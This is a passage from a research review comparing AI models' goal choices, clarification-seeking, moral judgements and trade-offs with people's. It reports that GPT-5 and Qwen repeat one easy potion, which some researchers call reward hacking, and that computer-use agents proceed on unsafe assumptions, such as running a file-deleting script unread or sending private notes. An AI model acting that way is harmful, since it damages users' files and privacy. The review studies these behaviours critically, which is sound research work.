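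The researchers then modelled each choice of potion as depending on a weighted sum of factors, including how often the potion had worked before. These statistical models explained people's choices better when they included latent progress than when they included only visible progress, although people differed in how they chose. This suggests that both past success and an unfinished search can attract people to a potion, while GPT-5's choices seem to reflect past success alone.

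### Is repeating a success "reward hacking"?

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B as "reward hacking". The term usually means scoring well without doing what the system's designers wanted, as when a coding program deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. Here it means repeatedly brewing a known potion for the positive feedback.

The label fits only if the player was supposed to learn the recipes, but the models weren't told that this was the aim. They were told that they were playing "an alchemy game where you create potions by combining ingredients", given the rules and asked in each round which potion they would like to create. Past free rounds were tagged with the word "Learning", but the models weren't asked to learn every recipe or vary their choices, and they weren't warned of a test. If the aim is to create potions, GPT-5 played much better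 than people. Its 87% success rate means about 125 full flasks in 144 rounds, against about 58 for the average person. Once GPT-5 had one recipe, trying an unknown one would have meant giving up a certain success for a small chance of another. Repeating the known recipe is a reasonable response to the instructions and doesn't exploit a loophole in them.

The human version of the game also cast players as apprentices, which suggests that they were there to learn. The text version that the models played didn't include this role.

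However, people didn't receive a reward for learning either, and nearly all of them spread their choices widely. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version with the same instructions as people, and it also chose very few potions. The wording therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The game should measure what players tend to do when nobody has stated the aim, and GPT-5's tendency clearly differs from people's. But the game had no rule against repetition, and "reward hacking" suggests that GPT-5 broke one. Molinaro and colleagues didn't run a version that asked players to learn every recipe, which would show whether GPT-5 explores when a prompt calls for it.

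The researchers also ran a second game that states its aim, adapted from a study of how people commit to goals. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many fishing nets as possible with crab, octopus or fish. Each round offers some amount of each animal, but a net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches loses whatever is already in it. The offers drift and sometimes jump, so it is often worth abandoning a half-full net, but people tend to keep filling it for too long.

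The researchers estimated how large the benefit of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player's threshold would be 0. People averaged 3.2, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 2.7 and GPT-5 4.6. Centaur's threshold was −1.7, so it switched too readily. Claude kept its first choice of animal in 30 of its 40 runs and switched only once in each of the others.

GPT-5 kept to a goal longer than people did but filled nearly as many nets (36.7 against 38.6). Its choices may therefore be closer to people's when the prompt states an aim, although the two games differ in too many other ways to be sure. Gemini filled 39.0 nets and didn't differ significantly from people on any of the three measures. Molinaro and colleagues warn that the human data from this game were public, so Gemini may have trained on them. They also point out that matching people isn't a merit here, because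 the human habit loses points. Qwen kept to a goal about as long as people but filled only 34.1 nets, partly because it often switched to the wrong animal.

### Changing the prompt, the names and the interface

The researchers also varied the potion game to see if this would bring the models' choices closer to people's. In one version, the prompt asked for up to 100 words of step-by-step reasoning before each answer. In another, a persona prompt described the model as a university student taking part in a study for course credit. In a third, acrobatic moves replaced the potions, and actions such as "tuck" and "jump" replaced the ingredients. The table shows the average goal entropy in these versions, and at a temperature of 0 instead of 1. People averaged 1.67 in the original game.

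| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.73 | not run | not run |
| Student persona | 1.56 | 0.08 | 0.20 | not run | not run |
| Acrobatic moves | 1.02 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.19 |
| Temperature 0 | 1.30 | not available | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

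Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's goal entropy until it no longer differed significantly from people's. But it also made Gemini less repetitive than people. Gemini chose the same potion twice in a row 30% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and completed 4.4 cycles through the six potions per game, compared with 2.0 for people. GPT-5 narrowed its choices further and succeeded in 99% of free rounds.

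The student persona had little effect on GPT-5 or Qwen. It raised Gemini's cycles to about ten per game, five times the human average, although a real student who wanted the course credit might well do less.

Renaming the goals changed some models' results but made no model human-like. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that the names made little difference, but Claude's success in free rounds rose from 7% to 45% in the acrobatics version, which had the same rules and answer format. Gemini's effective number of goals fell from 4.5 to 2.8. No people played the renamed versions, so we don't know whether their choices would have narrowed too.

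Most of the variety in Centaur's goals came from random sampling. At a temperature of 1, its goal entropy was fairly close to people's, but at 0 it chose the same goal almost every time. Gemini still chose a variety of goals at a temperature of 0.

The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on screen to test whether the text format had caused the gap. They gave the model a web address, told it to complete the task there and set its reasoning to medium. Its goal entropy was 0.30, equivalent to about 1.4 potions, and it differed significantly from people on every measure except the position of its favourite potion. Unlike GPT-5, it kept choosing the same potion with the same ingredients whether or not they had worked, and it succeeded in only 27% of free rounds. The text format can't be the only reason for the gap, but the researchers acknowledge that a model working on screen may misread the picture or the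 controls and repeat a failed recipe without preferring it.

### Exploration when the aim is fixed

A model may stick to one potion because it lacks a good way to explore. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studied exploration with the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover new ones. Everyone has the same aim, to discover as many elements as possible, so the game tests which intermediate steps a player chooses. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything.

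People discovered 42 elements on average. With 500 attempts each, GPT-4o discovered 35, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 discovered 25 and 9. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, discovered 177. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as people. The human players could stop whenever they liked and averaged about 159 attempts, so the totals understate how far GPT-4o was behind them and overstate o1's lead.

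Pan and colleagues looked for two motives behind the choices. One is uncertainty, the pull of elements that the player has hardly used:

U = √(log T ÷ (t + 1))

Here T is the number of rounds so far and t is how many times the player has used the element. After 100 rounds, with natural logarithms, an unused element scores 2.1 and one used nine times scores 0.7. The other motive is empowerment, which here means the prospect of opening up further discoveries. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player who thinks ahead will try to make a human first.

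People's choices reflected both motives. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave empowerment almost no weight, whereas o1 gave it more than people did. A higher temperature made the weaker models try neglected elements more often but didn't make them think further ahead. Prompts with explicit strategy hints didn't significantly improve GPT-4o's results.

Pan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the larger Llama model, which processes text through a long series of layers. Signals related to uncertainty and to the final choice were strongest in the first two layers, while signals related to empowerment peaked at layer 72. This suggests that the model had largely settled its choice before it computed which element would be most useful, although the researchers say the cause is still unclear.

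Training a model to reason may therefore affect how it explores more than prompting it to reason does. But o1 may have remembered some of Little Alchemy 2's recipes, which are widely available online. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee exploration. GPT-5.4 could reason in the potion game but still chose very few goals.

### Inventing something to do

In both alchemy games, the researchers supplied the possible choices. Lu and colleagues instead asked people to imagine a room and invent at least three activities using the items in it, each with a goal and a way of keeping score. Some people saw a list of 32 items, and others saw the same list without seven of the most entertaining ones, such as the dice and the basketball. Half of the room types included another person and the other half included a mannequin, so that the researchers could tell whether people were interested in company or were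 reacting to a human shape.

In one condition, GPT-4o received only the instructions and the list. In the profile-matched condition, each run also received one participant's psychological profile, including their values and whether they tended to think systematically or intuitively. If GPT-4o differed from people only because it lacked information about who was choosing, the profiles should have narrowed the gap.

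In the rooms with another person, GPT-4o proposed social activities less often than people did. Of people's activities, 58% involved more than one player, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's without profiles and 24% with them. 83% of people proposed at least one social activity, such as a guessing game or a pillow fight. The wording may have contributed to this gap, since the instruction was to "use these items" and the list of items included the other person. GPT-4o may have been less ready than people to read this as an invitation to play together.

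People and GPT-4o also came up with different kinds of activities. 32% of people's ideas involved relaxing or household jobs, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's without profiles and 5% with matched profiles. Mental and artistic activities made up 74% of GPT-4o's ideas with matched profiles. Music made up 1% of people's ideas and more than 10% of GPT-4o's, with or without profiles.

People who valued openness to change invented activities that others found more novel and more fun. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o didn't reproduce such links between values and activities, even though it was given a profile stating the person's values.

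A separate group of 75 people rated the activities from 0 to 10 without knowing where they came from. They rated GPT-4o's profile-matched activities as more mentally demanding and less physically demanding than people's, with less use of the arms and lower body. Ratings for the use of hands, eyes and ears didn't differ. Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's lack of a body and of motives of its own, but the experiment didn't vary either of these factors.

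The raters also found GPT-4o's activities more novel and more fun, although the evidence for the difference in fun was weaker. Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GPT-4o can combine ideas freely because it never has to carry them out. The second is that post-training rewards answers that people find engaging, so it is unlikely to favour activities like lying on the sofa, even though many people would choose them.

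The design of the ratings may also have helped GPT-4o. The raters read descriptions and didn't try the activities, so good writing could have raised the scores. They also saw all 575 human activities but only the first one GPT-4o produced for each profile. If people's later ideas were weaker, this would have lowered the human average.

A bored person who wants suggestions may reasonably prefer GPT-4o's list, but it would give a researcher the wrong answer about how people would spend an hour in that room. The study covers only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and its results may not hold for later models.

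### Agents with no task at all

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the task altogether. An agent received a prompt telling it that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could store notes, write to a human operator and pass a message to itself, and the program then started it again with that message and its earlier history. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten of these cycles per run, and found three patterns:

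| Model | Built or researched something | Ran experiments on itself | Wrote philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 started with how ants find food, proposed a variation on a search algorithm inspired by ants, and wrote a simulation it had no way to run. Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first and then revised the experiment.

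No people did the task, so these runs can't show that models differ from people. The prompt may explain why the agents wrote about the nature of their own memory, which few people would probably choose to do with a free afternoon. It told the agents that they existed "in cycles" and were "designed for continuous exploration", and a person who received such a strange message might write about it too.

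The runs are better evidence that models differ from one another, though Szeider ran each model only three times and at low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2. xAI's Grok 4 showed all three patterns even at a temperature of 0, so low temperature alone doesn't explain why GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each showed only one.

### Which view the results favour

These experiments support the own-pattern view most. It predicts that each model will consistently favour certain goals, and that these goals will vary by model. In the potion game, the models differed from one another as much as most of them differed from people. GPT-5's choices were especially steady, with goal entropy at or below 0.12 in every text version of the game shown above, regardless of the prompt or the names of the goals.

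The stand-in view is poorly supported as a general claim about choosing goals. Silicon sampling relies on telling a model who is choosing, but doing so didn't fix the problem in either the potion game or the room. Gemini's results are a reason not to reject the view for every model, since they suggest that a model can come close to people on several measures without special training. A researcher would still have to check this for each model and task before using the model in place of people.

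The evidence for the embodiment view is mixed. The view predicts GPT-4o's neglect of rest, company and physical activity. But large gaps between models and people also appeared in the potion game, where the choices have little to do with hunger, tiredness or danger. Gemini's gap was also much smaller than GPT-5's, although neither model has a body.

The own-pattern view also has a difficulty, because GPT-5 chose goals differently in different settings. In the potion game, it repeated one easy goal for most of 144 rounds. In Szeider's runs, under a prompt that encouraged exploration, it set itself new projects and developed them over several cycles. A general label such as "unadventurous" fits the first result but not the second. To predict which goal GPT-5 will choose, someone would need its record on a similar task with similar instructions.

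## Do models act, ask or hold back as people do when a situation is unclear?

In the potion game, models could choose their own goal. Most users instead give a model a task but leave something out, often without noticing, so the model has to decide whether it knows enough to go ahead.

### Five ways to respond to an unclear request

Suppose Priya has an AI agent that can read her files and send email. She writes to it: "Dan from Tuesday's meeting would like the notes. Can you sort that out?" Priya has met Dan once. Her notes contain the agenda and the decisions, along with some private remarks about a colleague. The agent could:

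- **ask** Priya whether Dan should get the whole file
- **assume and proceed**, by emailing Dan everything
- **take a reversible step**, such as cutting the remarks and leaving the email in her drafts folder
- **escalate** to someone with more authority, such as the person who chaired the meeting
- **decline**, and explain why.

A human assistant would have the same options and would probably choose by roughly weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a question. Let p be the chance that the obvious reading of the request is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

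pL > c

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Priya doesn't want Dan to see everything, a leak would be as bad for her as losing an hour, and answering a question would take her two minutes. The expected loss from sending the file is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent prepares a draft instead, a wrong one would take Priya five minutes to fix, so the expected loss is one minute and the agent can go ahead without asking.

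Each question an agent asks interrupts the work and makes a supervisor switch attention, as Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) point out in *LHAW*, a set of 285 agent tasks with missing information. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes people's questions as strategic, so an assistant that asked about everything would be no more human-like than one that never asked. The paper recommends that models ask only when the answer would change the result.

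### Do models ask less than people?

*When to Ask, When to Answer* cites research from 2023 and 2024 which found that language models asked for clarification less often than people did. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) compared people with newer models in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*.

In one shopping task, a language model plays a customer who wants one particular product but describes it loosely. The assistant can talk to the customer for up to 15 turns and then ranks 15 similar products. It succeeds if it puts the right one first, which a random guess would do about 7% of the time. Fifty people recruited online and 14 models played the assistant. People succeeded 48% of the time. The best model, GLM-5.1, succeeded 37% of the time, and the median model about 25%.

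People's lead over the typical model is fairly convincing, but their 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 could easily be chance, because the standard errors on those two figures are 7 and 6 percentage points. The test also used only five products, and the results varied a lot between them. People found the right antacid 67% of the time, while no model did so more than 39% of the time. People also succeeded 67% of the time with dog treats, but 13 of the 14 models did better.

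Dai and colleagues also report that models identified the intended task only 22% to 32% of the time, on average, across shopping, coding and office work. Those figures aren't comparable with the human 48%, because people received the most concrete kind of opening request and the models' figures come from vaguer ones, such as "I need something to keep him busy". The researchers also ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate how well the same models do when they reason before replying.

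When the models were given transcripts of conversations that people had conducted, the median model's success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could often work out what the customer wanted once a person had asked the questions.

This leaves open whether models can't ask good questions or just tend not to. Results from a version of the game Battleship suggest that the strongest models can ask good questions. More than 40 people played it for researchers at MIT and Harvard, with one player asking questions to locate hidden ships and another answering. According to VietNamNet's *Dạy tác nhân AI đặt câu hỏi tốt hơn* ("Teaching AI agents to ask better questions"), leading models finished in fewer turns than people, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout beat people in only 8% of games. But asking is part of the rules in Battleship, whereas the assistant in the shopping task had to judge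 for itself when it knew enough.

Models differ greatly in when they make that judgement. Across shopping, coding and office work, GPT-5.4 talked for an average of 1 to 2.5 turns before committing to a task, while Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B took 6 to 8.5. The order of the models was almost the same in all three kinds of work, as the own-pattern view would predict. But talking for longer wasn't enough by itself. With the vaguest shopping requests, Qwen3.5-9B still found the right product only 16% of the time.

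Failing to notice ambiguity only partly explains why models don't ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Newer models don't reliably ask more often. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place pieces in a shared task. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8%, and the later GPT-5.5 in 8.8%.

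Getting a model to ask more questions can also make it less useful. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested different strategies with simulated users. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, a strategy of asking for clarification cut wrong assumptions per conversation from 0.81 to 0.28. But the conversations became more than twice as long, many of the model's questions were repetitive or irrelevant, and accuracy fell from 63% to 60%.

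### Asking for something the model can't see

Sometimes the user's words are clear but the model lacks the information it needs to answer. In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) showed 22 models pictures in which something hid or blurred the answer. In one set, blocks covered an object. The model could name the object, say that it didn't know, or suggest moving the blocks. If it suggested moving them, it received a clearer picture and another turn.

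The models averaged 98.3% on these objects in plain view and 8.2% when blocks hid them, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini all scored zero on the hidden objects and almost never suggested moving the blocks. The researchers had removed pictures that the models could often name at the first attempt, which cut the whole collection from 17,909 examples to 7,557. The low scores therefore apply only to pictures where guessing usually fails.

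A model that asks may not understand what it needs. When the researchers replaced the useful suggestions with senseless ones, such as rewinding a video when the picture was a sketch, one older model chose the senseless ones 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones.

De Min and colleagues expect that a person would ask someone to move the blocks, which is surely right for most people. But their main results cover only models, so the size of the human advantage is unknown. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* also reports results only for models. It describes DiscoBench, a test of web search agents in which the agent can search, ask the user or answer at each stage. Eleven models from 2026 often failed to ask when a query was ambiguous, and the best, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, got 43.1% of the tasks right.

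### Agents that assume and proceed

An agent that misreads an instruction may delete files. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. It defines "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not that goal is safe, possible or sensible in context.

The benchmark has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop. In 30 of them, the danger comes from the context. For example, an agent shares meeting notes with colleagues and also sends the private notes in the same document, much like Priya's agent in the example above. Another 30 contain contradictory or impossible instructions. The remaining 30 leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often pick the one that deletes every file, going by its name without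 looking inside.

Another model, o4-mini, read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had intended to go ahead blindly and whether it had managed to do so. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 93.75% of the time in a sample of 48 runs, all from GPT-4.1. The results for the 30 tasks with missing information were:

| Model | Intended to proceed on an unsafe assumption | Carried it out |
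|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 77% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 37% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 47% |
| Average | 74% | 43% |

Each task counts for about 3 percentage points in this comparison, so small differences mean little. The two smallest models, from Alibaba and Meta, did less damage mainly because they couldn't finish what they started. Across all 90 tasks, agents intended to proceed blindly in 80.8% and did so in 41.3%.

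These figures don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues wrote the tasks to provoke the behaviour and refined them in trial runs until they reliably did. The test also gave agents few ways to ask. An agent could act on the desktop or end the run by declaring success or failure, but no simulated user could reply. Even so, it could usually have taken a safer path. Opening both scripts before running either would have added a step or two.

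Nobody appears to have tested people on these desktop tasks, or on any of the other workplace scenarios used to test agents. A careful employee would read an unfamiliar script before running it, but employees also make careless mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. The study found that these agents often took unsafe shortcuts, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether they did so more often than people would.

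### When a model interprets or advises

In the studies above, someone knew what the user wanted. But if a supervisor has seemed cold in the last two meetings, perhaps no one knows why, and the supervisor is unlikely to explain it to a chatbot. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short accounts of such situations, involving romance, friendship, teachers and work. In March 2025 they gave each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash.

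Only 9 of the 72 replies kept the uncertainty open, meaning that they acknowledged it, did not settle on one interpretation and gave no advice that depended on one. Most of the others failed because they gave such advice, which appeared in all 24 of Gemini's replies, 23 of GPT-4o's and 16 of Claude's. Many replies used words such as "maybe" but still led the reader to one conclusion, which could make the reader less willing to say "I don't know".

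The standard is demanding. In one case, a friend hadn't repaid a debt, and the user wondered whether the friend had forgotten or was avoiding the subject. Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended a direct but gentle conversation. The researchers counted this as closing the question, although talking to the friend is the obvious way to find out. They also asked the models to help someone "interpret" the situation, wording that encourages an interpretation. One researcher classified the replies, and no people answered the same prompts. Friends often jump to conclusions about an ambiguous text message too, so a rate of 9 in 72 might not be unusually low.

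*How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions*, from the business school INSEAD, describes a test in which eight models advised someone whose colleague might be impaired at work. The models chose whether to recommend dealing with it informally or reporting it through official channels. The researchers varied the profession, the level of risk, the evidence and whether the person had a formal duty to report.

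Mistral's model never recommended a formal report in its standard mode, even when patients or air passengers might be in danger. Gemini shifted quickly towards recommending formal reports as the risk rose. ChatGPT treated reporting as a routine procedure, and DeepSeek put more weight on legal liability. Possible physical harm affected the advice most. At a given level of risk, adding a formal duty to report made little difference, which is surprising because an employee with such a duty would normally report.

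Switching on a reasoning mode could reverse a model's advice. In a dangerous aviation case, Mistral's model went from recommending an informal approach to recommending an immediate report. This complicates the view that each model has its own pattern, since the pattern seems to depend on the mode as well as the model. INSEAD Knowledge gives no escalation rates and mentions no managers who judged the same cases, so its results show that models disagree but not which is closest to people.

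### Leaning towards inaction in moral dilemmas

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. Suppose a disease will kill 10 out of 10,000 children and a vaccine against it will kill 5 out of 10,000. A parent who refuses the vaccine because they couldn't bear to have caused a death shows omission bias, since refusing doubles the child's risk of death.

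People often hold back when an action would break a moral rule but do more good overall. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models favoured inaction in such cases more than people did. They gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people, chosen to represent the US population, and to several models of the time, including GPT-4o. This is one of the few results in this area with a proper human baseline.

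The models leaned towards inaction when acting meant breaking a rule, but this doesn't show a general reluctance to act. They were more willing than people to sacrifice self-interest when it conflicted with the common good.

A second experiment separated omission bias from a simpler tendency to answer "no". A model that said "no" to 80% of such questions would appear to favour inaction 80% of the time when asked "Should I intervene?", but only 20% of the time when asked "Should I stay out of it?" Testing only the first wording would therefore suggest a strong omission bias that didn't exist. Cheung and colleagues found that the models did favour inaction more than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards "no", so their advice could change with the wording. People didn't show this second bias.

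Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could also change a model's answers. They concluded that several earlier claims about models' moral preferences don't hold up. The wording experiments by Cheung and colleagues address part of this problem, but a percentage for how often a model favours inaction is still hard to interpret without the exact question.

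Experiments can also remove the option of holding back. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered, with the same wording and rating scales. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them to choose one of the available options. This made the models' answers comparable with people's, but it excluded declining, which is also a response to a dilemma. An experiment on allocating donated kidneys included the option of letting a coin decide, which is another way to avoid choosing.

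### Why models seem passive in one role and forward in another

Models favour inaction in moral dilemmas but may run a script without reading it, partly because inaction means different things in the two settings. In a dilemma, "don't intervene" is a complete answer, so a model that gives it has done what the user asked. If an agent stops, the job is left unfinished. A model that tends to complete whatever request it receives could therefore look cautious in a dilemma and reckless as an agent.

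Several findings fit this explanation. *When to Ask, When to Answer* describes current models as trained to answer the original prompt quickly, which would discourage questions in either role. Shayegani and colleagues found that agents sometimes justified a harmful step only by saying that the user had requested it. Nearly all the replies that Yuan and colleagues collected recommended that the user do something, in situations where the user had asked for an interpretation and having a conversation would break no moral rule.

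Post-training probably contributes as well. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without it, and concluded that it was the likely source of the biases towards inaction and "no". People who rate chatbot answers may object more to advice that causes harm than to advice that allows it. Developers who train agents have reason to reward finished tasks. If both guesses are right, chatbot training would push models towards inaction, while agent training would push them towards action.

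None of these studies tests the explanation directly, because they used different models on different tasks. A better experiment would have one model both advise and act on the same case. Researchers could ask the model whether Priya's assistant should send Dan the notes, and separately give it Priya's email account and her instruction. If the model recommended checking with Priya but then sent the notes without checking, the difference would be due to its role. Giving people both versions would show whether they too are more careful when advising than when acting.

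### Should a model do what a person would do?

A mismatch with people isn't necessarily a fault. Anthropic argues this in the constitution for its Claude models, a January 2026 document describing how it wants them to behave. The company suggests that Claude consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways Claude's situation differs from a human professional's.

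Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, and it may not remember earlier conversations. A human assistant might know that someone works for a competitor, and could ask a colleague or wait until the next day to reply. Claude may have no colleague to consult, and as a chatbot it has to reply immediately. Some users also try to deceive it. Because copies of a model share the same weights, they are likely to make the same mistake in many conversations.

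In the earlier inequality, most of these points raise p, the chance that the obvious reading is wrong. A model and a person could therefore follow the same rule and still decide differently. If Priya's human assistant knows Dan and puts the chance of a problem at 1%, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so a two-minute question isn't worth asking. An agent that knows nothing about Dan and puts the chance at 20% should ask.

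Handling 10,000 similar requests multiplies the interruptions from a model's questions as well as the harm from its mistakes, so the number of requests alone doesn't change whether the model should ask before acting on any one of them. But if every copy of the model makes the same mistake, extra caution is justified, because a person who finds a deceptive message that works on one copy can use it on all the others.

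In Claude's constitution, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working on long tasks in ways that people can see and undo, rather than always stopping to ask, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. It considers a pause most worthwhile just before a destructive step. Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, though it accepts that an exemplary professional might sometimes do so. Its reasons include doubts about Claude's judgement and the serious harm a false accusation could do.

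The argument is strongest when the model can't find out more. It doesn't justify running a script without opening it, since the agent could easily have read the script first. It also implies that a model needs more caution than a person before an irreversible step, but the agents in *Just Do It!?* showed very little. And it can't justify advice that changes when the user rewords the question, because the model still has the same facts.

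Critics could also reply that caution can harm people. If a model advises against reporting an impaired pilot because it can't verify the facts, the passengers bear the risk. The user can often check what the model can't, so the model can recommend finding out more and say what evidence would justify a report. A human friend with the same limited information could reasonably give the same advice.

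## Do models weigh competing considerations as people do?

Two advisers who know the same facts can still disagree because they weigh those facts differently. Researchers estimate these weights from the choices that people and models make.

### How to recover weights from choices

A researcher describes two options by a few attributes, varies the attributes from one question to the next, and records which option the chooser picks. The researcher then looks for the weights that best explain the picks, often with this formula:

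P(choose A) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)

A simple model gives the probability of choosing A over B as σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …), where each d is how much better A is than B on one attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and differ only in age, and 75% of people choose the younger one. If we count that age difference as d = 1, the weight of age is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. When the patients differ only in drinking, 60% choose the lighter drinker, which gives drinking a weight of 0.41 on the same basis. If the choice is then between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, the model predicts that σ(1.1 − 0.41), or about 67% of people, will choose the younger patient. If the real figure is very different, people aren't simply adding up the weighted attributes.

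When a person or model always gives the same answer, researchers can tell which consideration matters more, but not how much more. To measure the difference, they can change an attribute in small steps until the answer changes.

Many questions also get the same answer under different sets of weights, so they can't be used to distinguish those weights. For example, eight patients could cover every combination of young or old, light or heavy drinker, and healthy or with a history of cancer, which gives 28 pairs. One chooser gives youth 4 points, light drinking 3 and good health 2, and picks the patient with the higher total. A second chooser gives youth 8 points and keeps the other two the same, so youth outweighs drinking and health together. The two choosers agree on 27 of the 28 pairs. They disagree only when a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer is paired with an old light drinker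 in good health. The first chooser picks the old patient by 5 points to 4, and the second picks the young patient by 8 points to 5.

In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is at least as good on every attribute, so anyone who counts these attributes as advantages will give the same answer. Only the other nine pairs involve a trade-off. Agreement can therefore reach 96% even when the weights differ greatly.

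### Agreement on easy cases and disagreement on hard ones

The eight patients come from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had made such choices for three earlier studies. The researchers presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

In the experiment with 28 pairs, the young patients were 30 and the old ones 70. Light drinkers had one drink a month and heavy drinkers had five a day. The models agreed with the 289 human participants about the best two and the worst two patients, but often ranked the others differently. People tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 chose the younger patient whatever the other attributes were. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter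 drinker. People were more flexible and could favour an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, says that chatbots "fixate on a single factor" (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State University). That fairly describes these four models, but two Gemini models reproduced the human ranking exactly. The experiment also can't show how rigid the four models are, because with only two ages, a fixed rule of "youngest first" produces the same choices as a heavy weight on age. A pair aged 30 and 32 would distinguish the rule from the weighting, because a chooser who weighs age against health would probably let health decide.

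Another experiment used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The models mostly agreed with the majority of people on age and drinking. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, whereas people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models also favoured patients with more dependants when nothing else differed, but disagreed with people when age or drinking differed too. Like people, they counted dependants in a patient's favour, but they gave dependants a different weight.

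The models' choices differed most from people's in cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion. When more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them, but in the contested cases most models often chose the patient that most people had rejected. They put more weight than people did on the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less on time on the waiting list and obesity.

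When people are closely divided, a model that always gives the same answer differs from them mainly because it never varies, more than because of which side it picks. If people split 55 to 45 between two patients, a model that always picks the less popular patient has a total variation distance of 0.55 from them, and one that always picks the more popular patient has a distance of 0.45.

Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. People did this for all kinds of patient pairs, but models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but they still rarely chose these options.

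People may flip a coin to avoid responsibility, as Hosseini suggests, or because they think a lottery is the fair way to treat two equal claims. The models might use the coin less because of post-training that rewards definite answers, or because they rely mainly on one attribute and so seldom rate two patients as nearly equal. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The human participants came mostly from Western, educated populations, so people elsewhere might weigh the patients differently or use the coin less.

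### Deciding whom to trust

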